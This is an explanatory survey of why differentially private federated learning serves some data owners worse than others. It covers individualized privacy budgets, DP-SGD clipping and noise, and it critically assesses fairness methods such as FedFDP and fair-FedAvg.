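# Unequal accuracy among data owners in differentially private federated training

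## How private training limits each owner's influence

Differentially private federated training lets many people or institutions build one machine-learning model without pooling their data, and without the finished model revealing much about any single contribution. The owners keep their records, compute on them locally and send model updates to a server, which combines them. Differential privacy, a mathematical standard that Cynthia Dwork introduced in 2006, limits how far one contribution can shift the result. This limit reduces accuracy, and it does so more for some owners than for others. A model may do well on average and still do badly on one hospital's records, even if that hospital supplied as many records as each of the others. One cause is that owners may want different degrees of protection. The model learns less from the records of an owner who wants stricter protection, so it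 works less well for people like those in that owner's records.

### Who holds the data and who adds the noise

A data owner is a person or institution whose records are used in training and who may limit what the training reveals. In *INO-SGD*, a study of how such limits affect accuracy, Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026) note that European and Californian privacy law already gives owners some say over how others use their data. They expect the limits to vary with what the data contain. For example, a hospital at the centre of a disease outbreak has more positive cases than one far away, and so more reason to set a strict limit.

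In federated learning, a data owner that trains locally is called a client. Lange, Borchardt and Rahm (2025), in *Federated Learning With Individualized Privacy Through Client Sampling*, describe the most common scheme, FedAvg (federated averaging), in which each participating client trains the shared model on its own records and the server averages the resulting updates. The records never leave the client, but this alone does not make them private, because each update depends on them. Boenisch, Mühl and colleagues (2023), in *Have it your way*, describe attacks on trained models that detect whether a particular record was in the training set or reconstruct part of the data.

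Either the server or the clients must add noise. Under central differential privacy, the clients send their updates without noise, and the server sums them and adds noise to the total, so the owners have to trust the server. Under local differential privacy, each client adds noise to its own update before sending it. The owners then don't need to trust the server, but this typically takes more noise, as *DisAgg* (2026) notes in its definitions. When n clients add independent noise, the standard deviation of the total is √n times that of one client's noise. If 100 clients each add noise with standard deviation 1, the sum carries noise with standard deviation 10, where a trusted server would have added noise with standard deviation 1. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a practical guide, accordingly describes it as hard to keep models usable under local privacy.

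Distributed differential privacy is a middle option. Each client adds only a share of the noise (0.1 in the same example, which brings the total back to 1), and a cryptographic protocol lets the server see only the sum. Each client's own message then has a weak formal guarantee, but *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* (2025) argues that a local guarantee that looks √n times weaker than a central one should not be dismissed automatically if both have comparable security measures around them. The survey *From Euclidean to Graph-Structured Data* (2026) lists large deployments of distributed techniques at Google, Apple and Microsoft.

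Where noise is added matters for unequal accuracy. Clients that add their own noise can add more when they want more protection. When the server instead adds noise once, to the sum of the clients' updates, the noise is the same for every owner, and the system must meet stricter privacy requirements some other way.

### The definition, for everyone and for each owner

NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes differential privacy as a technology that quantifies the risk to individuals when their information appears in a dataset. The definition works by comparison. Take two datasets D and D′ that are identical except that one contains a single extra record; these are neighbouring datasets. Train on each of them with a randomized algorithm A. Because of the randomness, each dataset yields a whole distribution of possible models. The algorithm satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for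 every pair of neighbours and every set O of possible models,

Pr[A(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D′) ∈ O] + δ.

ε is the privacy budget, and a smaller ε means stronger privacy. At ε = 0 the two distributions are identical, so the model cannot depend on the data and is useless. At ε = 1 one record can make an outcome at most about 2.7 times as likely, and at ε = 3 about 20 times. Ignoring δ, an attacker who starts at even odds on whether your record was in the training set can become no more than 73 per cent sure at ε = 1 and 95 per cent sure at ε = 3.

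δ is a small allowance for failure. In *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016) recommend keeping it below 1/N, where N is the number of records. A procedure that published one record at random would meet the privacy definition with δ = 1/N, even though it would completely expose someone every time. Tian and colleagues give 0.1 to 10 as the usual range for ε and 10⁻⁵ as a typical δ.

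When everyone shares a single ε, it must be small enough for the most cautious owner. Individualized differential privacy (IDP) keeps the same inequality but lets ε depend on whose record differs between the two datasets. If one owner chooses ε = 1 and another ε = 8, removing one of the first owner's records can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most 2.7, compared with nearly 3,000 for the second owner. Boenisch and colleagues prove that training with the smallest ε for everyone satisfies every owner's individual guarantee, while individualized training as a whole satisfies ordinary differential privacy only at the largest ε.

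A data owner's privacy budget can itself reveal something about them, since a person who asks for unusual protection may have a particular reason for it. Boenisch and colleagues therefore want only the party that trains the model to know each owner's budget.

### One step of DP-SGD

The standard way to meet such a guarantee is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), which Abadi and colleagues introduced. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent takes a random batch of records and computes the gradient for each one (the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters would most increase its error on that record). It then averages the gradients and moves the parameters the opposite way. Because a gradient can be arbitrarily large, one record can have an unlimited effect on the model, so DP-SGD bounds that effect and adds noise.

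At each training step, each record enters the batch independently with probability q, the sampling rate, so the batch size varies. The algorithm then clips each record's gradient by scaling it down to length C, the clipping threshold, if it is longer than that. If C = 5 and the model has only two parameters, the gradient (6, 8) has length 10 and is halved to (3, 4), while the gradient (2, 2) has length about 2.8 and stays the same.

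The algorithm then computes the sum, here (5, 6), and adds noise to it. For each coordinate, it draws a random number from a Gaussian distribution whose standard deviation is the noise scale σ. If the draws are (4, −3), the noisy sum is (9, 3). Dividing by the expected batch size, say 2, gives (4.5, 1.5), and with a learning rate of 0.1 the update subtracts (0.45, 0.15) from the parameters. Tian and colleagues divide by the expected size because the actual size would leak a little information about who was in the batch.

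Here, as in the work of Tian and colleagues, σ is the noise scale. Privacy depends on the noise scale relative to the threshold, a ratio σ/C called the noise multiplier. Abadi and colleagues and Boenisch and colleagues write σ for the noise multiplier instead. In the example, a noise scale of 5 would be a noise multiplier of 1.

Clipping also distorts the update. It halved the length of the long gradient but left the short one unchanged. The records on which the model is most wrong tend to have the longest gradients, so clipping usually shortens theirs the most.

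### What the steps cost, and what a small budget can buy

Every step that uses a record reveals a little about it, and the losses accumulate. Accountants for differential privacy (programs, in this field) usually track them through the Rényi divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, because Rényi costs simply add up from one step to the next. For owner n the approximate total is

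Rényi privacy cost = 2Tα(q_n C_n)² / σ².

T is the number of training steps. The order α, which is greater than 1, sets how much weight the divergence gives to the rare outcomes that most distinguish the two distributions. The accountant tries many values of α and keeps the one that gives the best final guarantee. The sampling rate q_n is the probability that any given record of owner n enters a step, C_n is the clipping threshold for that owner's gradients, and σ is the noise scale, which all owners share. Another formula converts the Rényi bound into an ordinary ε at a chosen δ.

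Because the formula squares the sampling rate, halving an owner's rate cuts the privacy loss to a quarter, which is why sampling is so useful in private training. The formula comes from Mironov, Talwar and Zhang (2019), who proved it in *Rényi Differential Privacy of the Sampled Gaussian Mechanism* for independent sampling, a sampling rate of at most 1/5, a noise multiplier of at least 4, and a limited range of α. Tian and colleagues state it without those conditions, and some of their settings use a noise multiplier as low as 1, where the proof does not apply.

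In practice, people set a budget using software that computes the privacy loss numerically, not the closed form. Boenisch and colleagues use the library Opacus, Lange and colleagues use dp-accounting, and the survey *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025) describes several families of these numerical methods, called accountants. For a sampling rate of 0.01, a noise multiplier of 4, 10,000 steps and δ = 10⁻⁵, the accountant of Abadi and colleagues gives ε ≈ 1.26, while the best general theorem available before it gave 9.34. The formula above, converted with the rule that Tian and colleagues quote, gives about 2.2 for the same settings. It therefore overstates the privacy loss, but it gets the proportions about right, which is what matters for comparing owners.

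If the noise scale and the number of steps are fixed, only the sampling rate q_n and the clipping threshold C_n in the formula can differ between owners, and each owner's privacy budget caps their product. An owner with a smaller budget must therefore have a smaller sampling rate, a smaller clipping threshold, or both. In IDP-SGD, the method of Boenisch and colleagues, the Sample variant adjusts the sampling rate and the Scale variant adjusts the clipping threshold.

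It is hard to add more noise for the strict owner alone, because the noise goes onto the sum of the whole batch. Boenisch and colleagues considered grouping owners with the same budget into separate batches, each with its own noise, but rejected this because it loses much of the privacy that random sampling provides. Adding more noise for everybody would satisfy the strict owner but spoil the model for the rest. The strict owner could also drop out once the budget is gone, but that amounts to a sampling rate of zero from then on.

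Tian and colleagues calculate sampling rates for training with 1,000 steps, a clipping threshold of 1, a noise scale of 4 and δ = 10⁻⁵. An owner at ε = 8 can have a sampling rate of about 0.19, while an owner at ε = 0.6 can have only 0.019. Training therefore uses each of the first owner's records about 190 times and each of the second owner's about 19 times.

If both owners have 1,000 records, an average step includes 190 records from the loose owner and 19 from the strict owner. Each record contributes a gradient of length 1 at most, so the loose owner's part of the sum can be ten times as long. The imbalance arises even though the datasets are the same size, because an owner's maximum influence is the number of records times the sampling rate q_n times the clipping bound C_n, and the last two depend on the privacy budget. Tian and colleagues' central argument is that a perfectly balanced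 training set can still leave some owners underrepresented in the model.

Whether an owner with a strict privacy budget loses accuracy depends on the other owners' data. If all owners have similar records, the model can learn from owners with looser budgets what it doesn't learn from the strict ones, and a strict owner may lose very little accuracy. Boenisch and colleagues mostly assigned budgets to records at random, which is close to this case. Tian and colleagues gave each owner different classes of data, so no other owner could supply what the model missed. In that setting, the model's loss on the strict owner's data may even rise during training if the owners' gradients point in conflicting directions.

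Both groups trained in a single process, run by one party with access to all the records. Their owners were labels on parts of a dataset, and no client trained locally. Their results are direct evidence of how unequal budgets affect DP-SGD. They also give reason to expect similar problems in federated training, but experiments with clients are needed to measure how large those problems are.

### A record or a whole client

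The definition above protects one record, which is often the wrong unit in federated training. *DP-Hype* (2025) compares record-level privacy, which hides a single data point of a client from an attacker assumed to know all the others, with client-level privacy, which hides the influence of everything the client contributed. For client-level privacy, the neighbouring dataset D′ is D with one client's entire dataset added or removed.

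*DP-BREM* (2023) ties the choice between client-level and record-level privacy to who the clients are. When they are phones, perhaps millions of them, each device usually stores one person's data, so the whole device needs protection. When they are companies or hospitals, at most a few hundred, each record typically belongs to a different person, so record-level privacy protects that person.

Record-level and owner-level values of ε are not directly comparable. Without the δ term, a record-level guarantee of ε weakens to kε for a group of k records. A hospital with 500 records and record-level ε = 1 therefore has an owner-level ε of 500, which gives almost no protection. Similarly, a patient with three records in the set has a guarantee of only ε = 3. Boenisch and colleagues avoid this issue by assuming that every record comes from a different person.

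Client-level training applies the steps of DP-SGD to clients instead of records. The server samples clients, clips each client's whole update, sums the updates and adds noise, and q becomes the probability that a client takes part in a round. Lange and colleagues extend the Sample method to clients in this way. Clipping gives a client with 10,000 records and a client with 100 the same limit on update length, so having more data does not raise the limit on a client's influence.

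Record-level privacy is harder to achieve across clients when they do not trust the server. *From Euclidean to Graph-Structured Data* explains that simply distributing DP-SGD does not work, because the server does not control which records clients sample or how they compute updates, and the privacy accounting formula depends on both.

### Measuring who the model serves badly

Suppose ten owners share a model that is right 90 per cent of the time on data from nine of them and 40 per cent of the time on data from the tenth. Its average accuracy is 85 per cent, the same as that of a model that is right 85 per cent of the time for every owner, so the average alone doesn't distinguish the two. The average can even rise while one owner's accuracy falls sharply, if the other nine each gain a little.

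The remedy is to score the model separately on each owner's kind of data and then look at the lowest scores and the spread. *When More Parameters Hurt* (2026) reports the average accuracy across clients, the accuracy of the worst client, and the gap between the two. The gap is 45 points for the first model in the example and zero for the second. *FeDABoost* (2025) uses the variance, which is the average squared distance of each client's score from the mean. The first model's variance is 225, a standard deviation of 15 points. Unlike the worst owner's accuracy, variance can be improved by making the model worse for the owners it serves best. To guard against this, *FeDABoost* also aims to lower the average loss.

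With thousands of clients, the single worst score may be due to chance in a tiny test set, so it is safer to average over the worst tenth. *CRAFT* (2026) reports results this way for a new method of combining client updates. On FEMNIST, a handwriting benchmark, the method beat the next-best one by 4.2 per cent on the best-served tenth of clients and by 16.2 per cent on the worst-served tenth. A single mean would have obscured the larger benefit to the worst-served clients.

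Most of these measures come from work on clients whose data differ, without privacy budgets. In *FAIRVAR*, Kharaghani, Dadras and Löfstedt (2025) attribute unequal performance in that setting to some clients having disproportionate influence on the shared model. Unequal privacy budgets also make influence disproportionate, so the same measures apply. Tian and colleagues study owners who each hold mostly one class of images, and report the loss and recall (the share of a class's images that the model labels correctly) for each owner's group.

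A strict owner's low accuracy does not prove that its privacy budget is the cause, because some data are harder to learn. Tian and colleagues observe that a strict owner with easy data may do as well as a loose owner with difficult data. A fair comparison keeps each owner's data fixed, changes only the budgets, and measures how much each owner's accuracy changes.

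## One budget for everyone: groups that still lose more accuracy

Even when every record has the same ε, private training reduces accuracy more for some groups than for others, an effect researchers call disparate impact. Unequal budgets therefore explain only part of the accuracy gap between owners. An owner with a strict budget whose data are also rare or hard to learn loses accuracy for both reasons.

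### The 2019 study

In *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019) trained models with and without DP-SGD and compared how much accuracy each group lost. They trained a gender classifier on 29,500 photographs of lighter-skinned faces and 500 of darker-skinned faces, and DP-SGD reduced accuracy more on the darker-skinned faces. They trained a tweet classifier on 60,000 tweets in standard American English and 1,000 in African-American English, using privacy budgets of ε = 3.87 and ε = 8.99. At both budgets, the private model learned the standard American English tweets almost perfectly but was much less accurate than the ordinary model on the African-American English tweets. They also trained an age classifier on 60,000 faces and measured its accuracy on 72 combinations of age, gender and skin colour. DP-SGD reduced accuracy most on the combinations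 where the ordinary model was least accurate.

Some of this evidence is weak. The face test set had 5,000 images in the same proportions as the training set, so it included only about 83 darker-skinned faces. After two days of training, the tweet model could not match the ordinary one at ε below 10, so the researchers made the task easier by giving about 90 per cent of tweets an emoji linked to their class and group.

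A classifier of plants and animals trained with differential privacy at ε = 4.67 nearly matched the non-private model on large classes such as birds, with 20,574 images, and did much worse on small ones, the smallest of which had 1,119. Class size did not fully explain the difference, because the private model also did well on reptiles, which were scarce.

The clearest example uses MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov cut the training images of the digit 8 from 5,851 to 500, kept about 6,000 of every other digit, and trained at ε = 6.23. Without privacy, the model got 97 per cent of the 8s and 99 per cent of the 2s right. With privacy, those figures fell to 77 and 98 per cent. When they varied the noise, the gap between the two digits stayed at 20 points or more, compared with less than 3 without privacy. Larger batches narrowed the gap but used more of the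 privacy budget, and longer training did not narrow it. With only 50 images of the digit 8, the model could not learn it at any ε below 10.

Only one of the experiments was federated. It used the Reddit posts of 80,000 users, averaging 247 posts each, to train a model that predicts the next word. In each round, 100 users trained locally and the server applied client-level privacy to their updates. The private and ordinary models ended with nearly the same accuracy, a little over 18 per cent, but the private model used a smaller vocabulary. It was less accurate than the ordinary model for users who wrote with 500 to 1,000 different words, about as accurate for users with larger vocabularies, and much more accurate for users with tiny ones. These last users wrote mostly in emoji and symbols, which the researchers had replaced with a single placeholder, so their text was very easy to predict.

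This run is weak evidence of how much accuracy is lost under a real privacy budget. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov give no ε for it, saying only that it was larger than in their other experiments. They clipped updates to length 10, so one user could move the average of 100 updates by up to 0.1, and they added noise with a standard deviation of 0.001. The noise multiplier was therefore about 0.01, which gives almost no privacy protection. The MNIST runs used 0.8.

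### What later work confirmed and corrected

*DP-SGD vs PATE* (Uniyal, Naidu and colleagues, 2021) reproduced the effect on MNIST, using 500 images of the 8 and 5,000 of each other digit. It compared DP-SGD with PATE, which trains many "teacher" models on separate slices of the private data and has them vote on labels for public data. PATE adds noise to the votes and trains a "student" model on the result. PATE lowered accuracy on the 8s too, but was roughly twice as accurate on them as DP-SGD at the same ε. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the paper only halved the number of 8s, yet both methods got under 5 per cent of them right. PATE also needs public data, which a hospital may not have.

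Rodríguez-Gálvez, Granqvist and colleagues (2021), in *Enforcing fairness in private federated learning*, found the same accuracy gap in federated training on a census dataset and on handwriting data they had altered to be less fair. Tian and colleagues add that the gap can occur within a single owner's data when those data come from groups that differ in size and difficulty.

Explanations for these unequal losses have changed. The 2019 study attributed them to both rarity and complexity, but many readers took away mainly rarity. In *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization under the Fairness Lens* (2021), Tran, Dinh and Fioretto concluded from their experiments that a group's share of the data may not be a main factor. They instead emphasized the length of the group's gradients, which tends to grow with the size of the input values. In *Disparate Impact in Differential Privacy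 from Gradient Misalignment* (2022), Esipova, Ghomi and colleagues found gaps between men and women in two census datasets with balanced numbers of each.

### How clipping and noise do the damage

Clipping shortens the longest gradients most, so it can turn the whole step away from the direction that would help the records with those gradients. Suppose a batch holds two ordinary records with gradients (1, 0) and one rare record with gradient (0, 10), and the threshold is 1. Without clipping, the sum is (2, 10), which is 11 degrees away from the direction that would help the rare record. With clipping, the sum is (2, 1), which is 63 degrees away, so the step mostly helps the ordinary records, which the model already had nearly right.

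Esipova and colleagues argue that this change of direction causes most of the harm, because a larger learning rate can make up for a sum that is only too short. They tested this on MNIST with few 8s and no noise. Accuracy on the 8s was 93.5 per cent for a model that took steps in the true direction with the clipped length, and 84.1 per cent for one that took steps in the clipped direction with the true length.

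Tran and colleagues had already worked out when clipping costs one group more than another. For convex losses, and to a close approximation, group a suffers more than group b whenever

‖g_a‖ (p_a − p_a²/2) ≥ (5/2) C + ‖g_b‖ (1 + p_b + p_b²/2).

Here g_a is the average gradient of group a, ‖g_a‖ is its length, p_a is the group's share of the records, and C is the clipping threshold. Group a can lose more accuracy than group b even when the two are the same size, because the condition then holds once ‖g_a‖ exceeds about 4.3‖g_b‖ + 6.7C.

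The condition is not useful for most small groups, though. If group a makes up 1 per cent of the data, the inequality holds only if its average gradient is at least about 250 times as long as the other group's. On Adult, one of the census datasets, Esipova and colleagues found that the lower bound behind the condition was negative at every step, so it did not show that clipping was hurting one group more. Their own bound uses the angles between gradients as well as their lengths, and it stayed close to the measured gap due to gradient direction.

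The noise is the same for every group, but some groups have less signal to offset it. In the 2019 MNIST runs, a batch of 256 images held two or three 8s and about 28 of each other digit. Clipping limited each image's gradient to length 1, so the gradients of the 8s could add up to a length of at most about 2.3, and those of the 2s to about 28. The noise in any one direction had a standard deviation of 0.8. In a single step, the combined gradient of the 2s could be 35 times that size, and that of the 8s only about three times.

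Tran and colleagues describe a further route. In one training step, noise adds roughly

½ η² v · Tr(H_a)

to the loss of group a, where η is the learning rate and v is the variance of the noise in each coordinate of the update. Tr(H_a), the trace of the Hessian matrix, measures how sharply the group's loss rises when the parameters move at random. For a simple classifier it grows with the size of the inputs and with 1 − Σf², where the f are the probabilities that the model gives to each class. With two classes, that quantity is 0.5 for a record the model is undecided about and about 0.02 for one it classifies with 99 per cent confidence. The same noise therefore does about 25 times as much harm to the undecided record.

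It is still unclear whether clipping or noise matters more. Noise is the larger problem when the clipping threshold is high, and clipping when it is low. Esipova and colleagues argue that noise tends to cancel out over many steps, while clipping pushes the model in the same direction each time. The 2019 results only partly fit this. Accuracy on the 8s was 93 per cent with either clipping or noise alone, and fell to 77 per cent only with both. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov guess that gradients for the rare digit are long enough to outweigh the noise until clipping shortens them.

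### Thresholds that follow the typical client

A higher clipping threshold adds more noise, because the noise scale is proportional to the threshold, while a lower one causes more distortion. *Private and Communication-Efficient Federated Learning based on Differentially Private Sketches* (Zhang, Xie and Yin, 2024) describes a 2021 version of federated averaging that addresses this tradeoff by adjusting the threshold during training to a chosen quantile of the clients' update lengths. The paper also cites work showing that clipping distorts the average more when client updates are more spread out.

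Clipping updates at their median length suits the typical client but not one with an unusually large update. Suppose nine clients have updates of length 1 and a tenth has an update of length 10. The median is 1, so the tenth client's update is scaled down to a tenth of its length. To keep that update whole, the server would have to raise the threshold to 10 and add ten times as much noise to the sum of all the updates.

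The gap then has less chance to close later. Suppose the model comes to fit the other nine clients, and their updates shrink to 0.2 while the tenth client's stays at 10. Under a fixed threshold of 1, the tenth client would now supply more than a third of the total length of the clipped updates, so training would favour it more. Under the median rule, the threshold also falls to 0.2, and the tenth client still supplies only a tenth. The lower threshold reduces the noise, which helps everyone, but it also removes the extra influence that would help the tenth client catch up under a fixed threshold.

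### Repairs for data in one place

The early fixes assume that one party holds all the records and can see every gradient. *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (Xu, Du and Wu, 2020) gives each group its own clipping threshold. Tran and colleagues add two penalties to the training objective, one for differences between groups in the effect of clipping and one for differences in curvature. On a bank-marketing dataset, well-chosen penalties narrowed the gap between the groups and lowered the excess loss of both. The penalties slow training, and Tran and colleagues leave open how to choose their weights, though they suggest an automatic method that would use more of the privacy budget.

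Esipova and colleagues try to keep clipping from changing the direction of the summed gradient. They build on an existing method that multiplies every gradient in the batch by the same factor, C/Z, which preserves the direction of their sum. Z is meant to be at least the length of the longest gradient. The existing method discards any gradient longer than Z, which is bad for rare groups. They clip it to C instead, and adjust Z during training using a noisy count of the gradients that are too long. Unlike the other two repairs, theirs does not require knowing which group a record belongs to.

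They compared the methods on MNIST at ε = 5.90, with 8s making up about 1 per cent of the data, and on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, at ε = 2.49. The CelebA task was to predict gender, and the rare group was people wearing glasses. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Method | Digit 2 | Digit 8 | No glasses | Glasses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No privacy | 98.0 | 84.3 | 95.8 | 89.7 |
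| DP-SGD | 89.0 | 26.3 | 86.5 | 74.0 |
| Thresholds per group (Xu and colleagues) | 89.5 | 59.3 | 91.8 | 79.7 |
| Equal scaling, long gradients discarded | 90.6 | 62.0 | 93.1 | 82.5 |
| Equal scaling, long gradients clipped (Esipova and colleagues) | 92.0 | 65.5 | 94.2 | 84.5 |

In these runs, the repairs also improved accuracy for the common groups. But even with the best repair, accuracy on the digit 8 was almost 19 percentage points lower than without privacy. DP-SGD got only 26 per cent of the 8s right in these runs, compared with 77 per cent in the 2019 study, at almost the same ε and with about the same share of 8s. The size of the gap depends heavily on the network and the training settings, so a figure from one system can't be assumed to hold for another.

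These repairs can also increase the privacy loss, because each makes an additional query to the private data, but with one shared budget the increase can be tiny. Esipova and colleagues add about ten times as much noise to their count as to the gradients, relative to what one record can contribute. By the Rényi formula, the count then adds about a hundredth as much privacy loss as the gradients, and they report the same ε as DP-SGD to three significant digits. They also describe the extra ε of Xu and colleagues' method as negligible.

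When owners have individual privacy budgets, the same count can take up too much of a strict owner's budget. Suppose that owner gets more privacy through a clipping threshold one tenth of the others', as in the Scale form of IDP-SGD. Its gradients then cause a hundredth of the privacy loss that the others' gradients do, which already uses its whole budget. But each of its records still adds a full one to the count if its gradient is too long, so the count causes as much privacy loss for this owner as for any other, enough to use up the entire budget by itself. Giving the strict owner a lower sampling rate instead, as in Sample, avoids the problem because it reduces the privacy loss from the count and the gradients together. Whether a fairness repair fits within strict owners' budgets therefore depends on how the system enforces those budgets.

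### FedFDP: weighting records by their loss

Ling, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *FedFDP*, brought the problem into federated training. Each client runs DP-SGD on its own records and adds its own noise, so the protection is record-level, and all clients have the same ε. Their measure of unfairness is the variance of the clients' losses,

Ψ = Σ p_i (F_i − F)²,

where F_i is the model's loss on client i's data, F is the average loss, and p_i is the client's share of all records. Training minimises the average loss plus λ/2 times this variance. The fairness parameter λ sets how much the variance counts, and λ = 0 gives ordinary private federated averaging.

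In practice the variance term becomes a weight. The client multiplies each record's gradient g by 1 + λΔ, where Δ is that record's loss minus the average loss across clients. If λ = 0.5, a record whose loss is 1 above the average has a weight of 1.5, and one whose loss is 1 below it has a weight of 0.5. Then the client clips. Ling and colleagues combine the two steps, which they call fair clipping, into one multiplier:

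min(1 + λΔ, C/‖g‖).

Clipping cancels the weight on hard records with long gradients, where it would matter most. Ling and colleagues use C = 0.1 in their experiments. A hard record with a gradient of length 1 and a weight of 1.5 is therefore clipped to length 0.1, just as in plain DP-SGD. The weight makes a difference only to records whose weighted gradient is still shorter than C. Fair clipping can therefore reduce the influence of records that the model already handles well, but it can't increase the influence of a hard record with a long gradient. Ling and colleagues acknowledge that when C is small, only the clipping has an effect.

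The multiplier can also be negative. If the average loss is 2 and λ = 1, a record with a loss of 0.5 has a weight of −0.5. The privacy guarantee requires a limit on the length of each gradient, but the formula caps only positive weights, so it doesn't limit gradients with negative weights. Keeping λ below one divided by the average loss prevents negative weights.

To work out Δ, the clients need the average loss, so each client reports its own loss every round. To protect its private records, the client caps each record's loss at a bound, takes the average and adds noise. Each round's bound is the noisy average from the round before, so Ling and colleagues don't have to guess a good one. But an average of capped values can't exceed the cap, so apart from noise the bound can't rise. If half of a client's records have a loss of 0 and half have a loss of 2, and the model is not improving, the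 true average stays at 1. Starting from the paper's initial bound of 2.5, the client would report 1, then 0.5, then 0.25. Clients with the highest-loss records would understate their losses the most.

The gradients and the reported loss both draw on the same records, so the Rényi privacy budgets they use add up. With a noise multiplier of 2 on the gradients and 5 on the loss, reporting the loss uses roughly 16 per cent as much budget as the gradients do. A strict client that raised only its gradient multiplier, from 2 to 10, would use four times as much budget on reporting the loss as on its gradients.

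Ling and colleagues also look for the best λ. They prove an upper limit on the remaining loss that shrinks in proportion to the number of rounds and has a single lowest point as a function of λ. The proof assumes that losses are strongly convex, which is not true of neural networks, and that clipping never lowers the multiplier, which is unlikely with a threshold of 0.1. The limit is also meaningful only if the average multiplier exceeds one half. In their experiments, Ψ falls and then rises as λ grows, so a best λ does exist, but finding it takes trial and error, which would use up budget on private data.

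Ling and colleagues tested FedFDP at ε = 3.52 with ten simulated clients whose mix of classes differed sharply. The baselines were private versions of six federated methods, including plain federated averaging and q-FFL, which puts more weight on clients with high loss. FedFDP was more accurate than all of them on three image datasets: 95.13 per cent on MNIST against 93.95 for the best baseline, 85.99 against 84.15 on FashionMNIST (pictures of clothing), and 54.21 against 53.85 on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). A second table gives 94.13 for the same MNIST setting, which would put FedFDP only 0.18 points ahead of the best baseline. Their version without privacy reached 98.75, 87.70 and 62.38 per cent on the three datasets.

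The fairness figures are much harder to accept. Ψ lies between 0.004 and 10 without privacy, and between 280 million and 110 billion with it. FedFDP's value on MNIST, 23 billion, means that a client's loss typically differs from the average by about 150,000, whereas guessing at random among ten digits gives a loss of 2.3. A model that is right 95 per cent of the time can produce differences this large only if a few of its mistakes have implausibly large losses.

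Ling and colleagues report cuts in Ψ of 30, 7 and 28 per cent against the best baseline, but on each dataset the cut is no larger than the spread they report for their own results. Ψ also grows as the budget loosens. For federated averaging on FashionMNIST, it rises from 1.1 million at ε = 1 to 380 million at ε = 3, while accuracy rises from 62 to 84 per cent. The looser budgets allowed more rounds of training, so Ψ may mostly reflect how long the model trained. They don't report accuracy for the worst-served client, which would have settled the question.

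### A clipping threshold for each client

In *Mitigating Unfairness in Differentially-Private Federated Learning*, Du, Xiang and Wu (2025) protect whole clients and trust the server to add the noise. They found that privacy made results more uneven across clients, both for federated averaging and for q-FedAvg, a relative of q-FFL that is supposed to even them out. They argue that a fairness method applied before clipping can lose its effect once the server clips and adds noise, so they change the clipping.

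Their analysis follows that of Tran and colleagues, with clients in place of groups. After each round, the gap between one client's loss and the average depends on how well the clipped sum lines up with that client's gradient, and on the noise multiplied by the difference in curvature. They also bound how far privacy moves a client's contribution from its original update. The bound has two parts: the share of the update that clipping removes, and noise proportional to the largest threshold of any client. In the earlier example with ten clients, raising the unusual client's threshold from 1 to 5 would let it keep half its update and add five times as much noise for everyone.

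In every round, the server starts each client's clipping threshold at the length of that client's update, so that nothing is clipped, and then adjusts all the thresholds five times. It aims to lower the average loss, with a penalty for both clipping and noise, while keeping every sampled client's loss within α of the average. The server estimates the effect of each change from updates it already has, so the only extra work for clients is sending their current loss. On the slowest dataset, a round took 46.3 seconds instead of 32.5.

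Du and colleagues compared this method, fair-FedAvg, with four others: federated averaging (FedAvg), q-FedAvg, FairFed (which gives more weight to clients the model serves badly) and an adapted FedFDP with noise added at the server. All four clip every client at the median update length, so the comparison also tests a quantile threshold. The five datasets were a synthetic one with 100 clients, readings from 23 vehicle sensors, tweets from 1,101 accounts (Sent140), and FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10 with one class of image per client. The table shows the change from FedAvg to fair-FedAvg, with accuracies in per cent and variance in squared percentage points.

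| Dataset | Mean accuracy | Worst tenth of clients | Best tenth of clients | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 75.8 → 78.5 | 10.8 → 15.5 | 100 → 100 | 845 → 735 |
| Vehicle | 83.3 → 74.5 | 43.2 → 42.4 | 94.3 → 85.4 | 249 → 170 |
| Sent140 | 59.9 → 50.0 | 15.7 → 9.5 | 100 → 90.7 | 616 → 537 |
| FashionMNIST | 62.1 → 60.6 | 28.5 → 32.2 | 92.4 → 85.6 | 311 → 241 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50.3 → 49.9 | 42.0 → 43.2 | 57.0 → 57.0 | 23.0 → 16.9 |

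Fair-FedAvg had the lowest variance of the five methods on every dataset except FashionMNIST, where q-FedAvg's was lower. On the others, its variance was lower than the next-best method's by between 5 per cent (Sent140) and 30 per cent (Vehicle).

The worst-served clients gained accuracy on the synthetic data, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10. On Vehicle and Sent140 they lost accuracy, and the variance fell only because the best-served clients lost more. The Sent140 result is poor, since a mean accuracy of 50 per cent is about what guessing between positive and negative would score.

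The adapted FedFDP had lower variance than plain FedAvg on two of the five datasets and higher variance on three. Du and colleagues searched for its best λ and left out the noise that clients would normally add, so this is not a test of the original design. It is still the closest thing to an independent check, and the advantage that Ling and colleagues reported mostly did not appear.

Fair-FedAvg gives weaker privacy than its paper suggests. The experiments use a noise multiplier of 1, but the paper reports no ε. The FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10 runs had ten clients and 800 rounds, and if every client took part in every round, ε would be about 500. Sampling clients would lower that, but it is hard to hide one client among so few.

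The thresholds can also leak private information. The server computes them from the clients' raw updates and losses, and Du and colleagues argue that this needs no protection because the server never shares them. But the noise in each round is proportional to the largest threshold, and they assume an attacker who can see the noisy result of every round. If one client's threshold is 10 and all the others are near 1, the noise is about ten times as large when that client takes part, so the attacker can tell from the noise whether it did. Removing a client also changes the thresholds that the server picks for everyone else, which the privacy proof leaves out. To close the leak, the server would have to set the thresholds from noisy measurements and count those measurements against the privacy budget, as FedFDP does with its losses.

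## Giving one class a stricter or looser budget

When all owners have the same privacy budget, groups whose data are rare or hard to learn lose the most accuracy. When owners choose their own budgets, a group with plentiful, ordinary data can also end up with lower accuracy because its owners asked for more privacy. Boenisch and colleagues tested this by training an image classifier with IDP-SGD, giving one class of images at a time a stricter or looser budget than the rest, and measuring the effect on that class.

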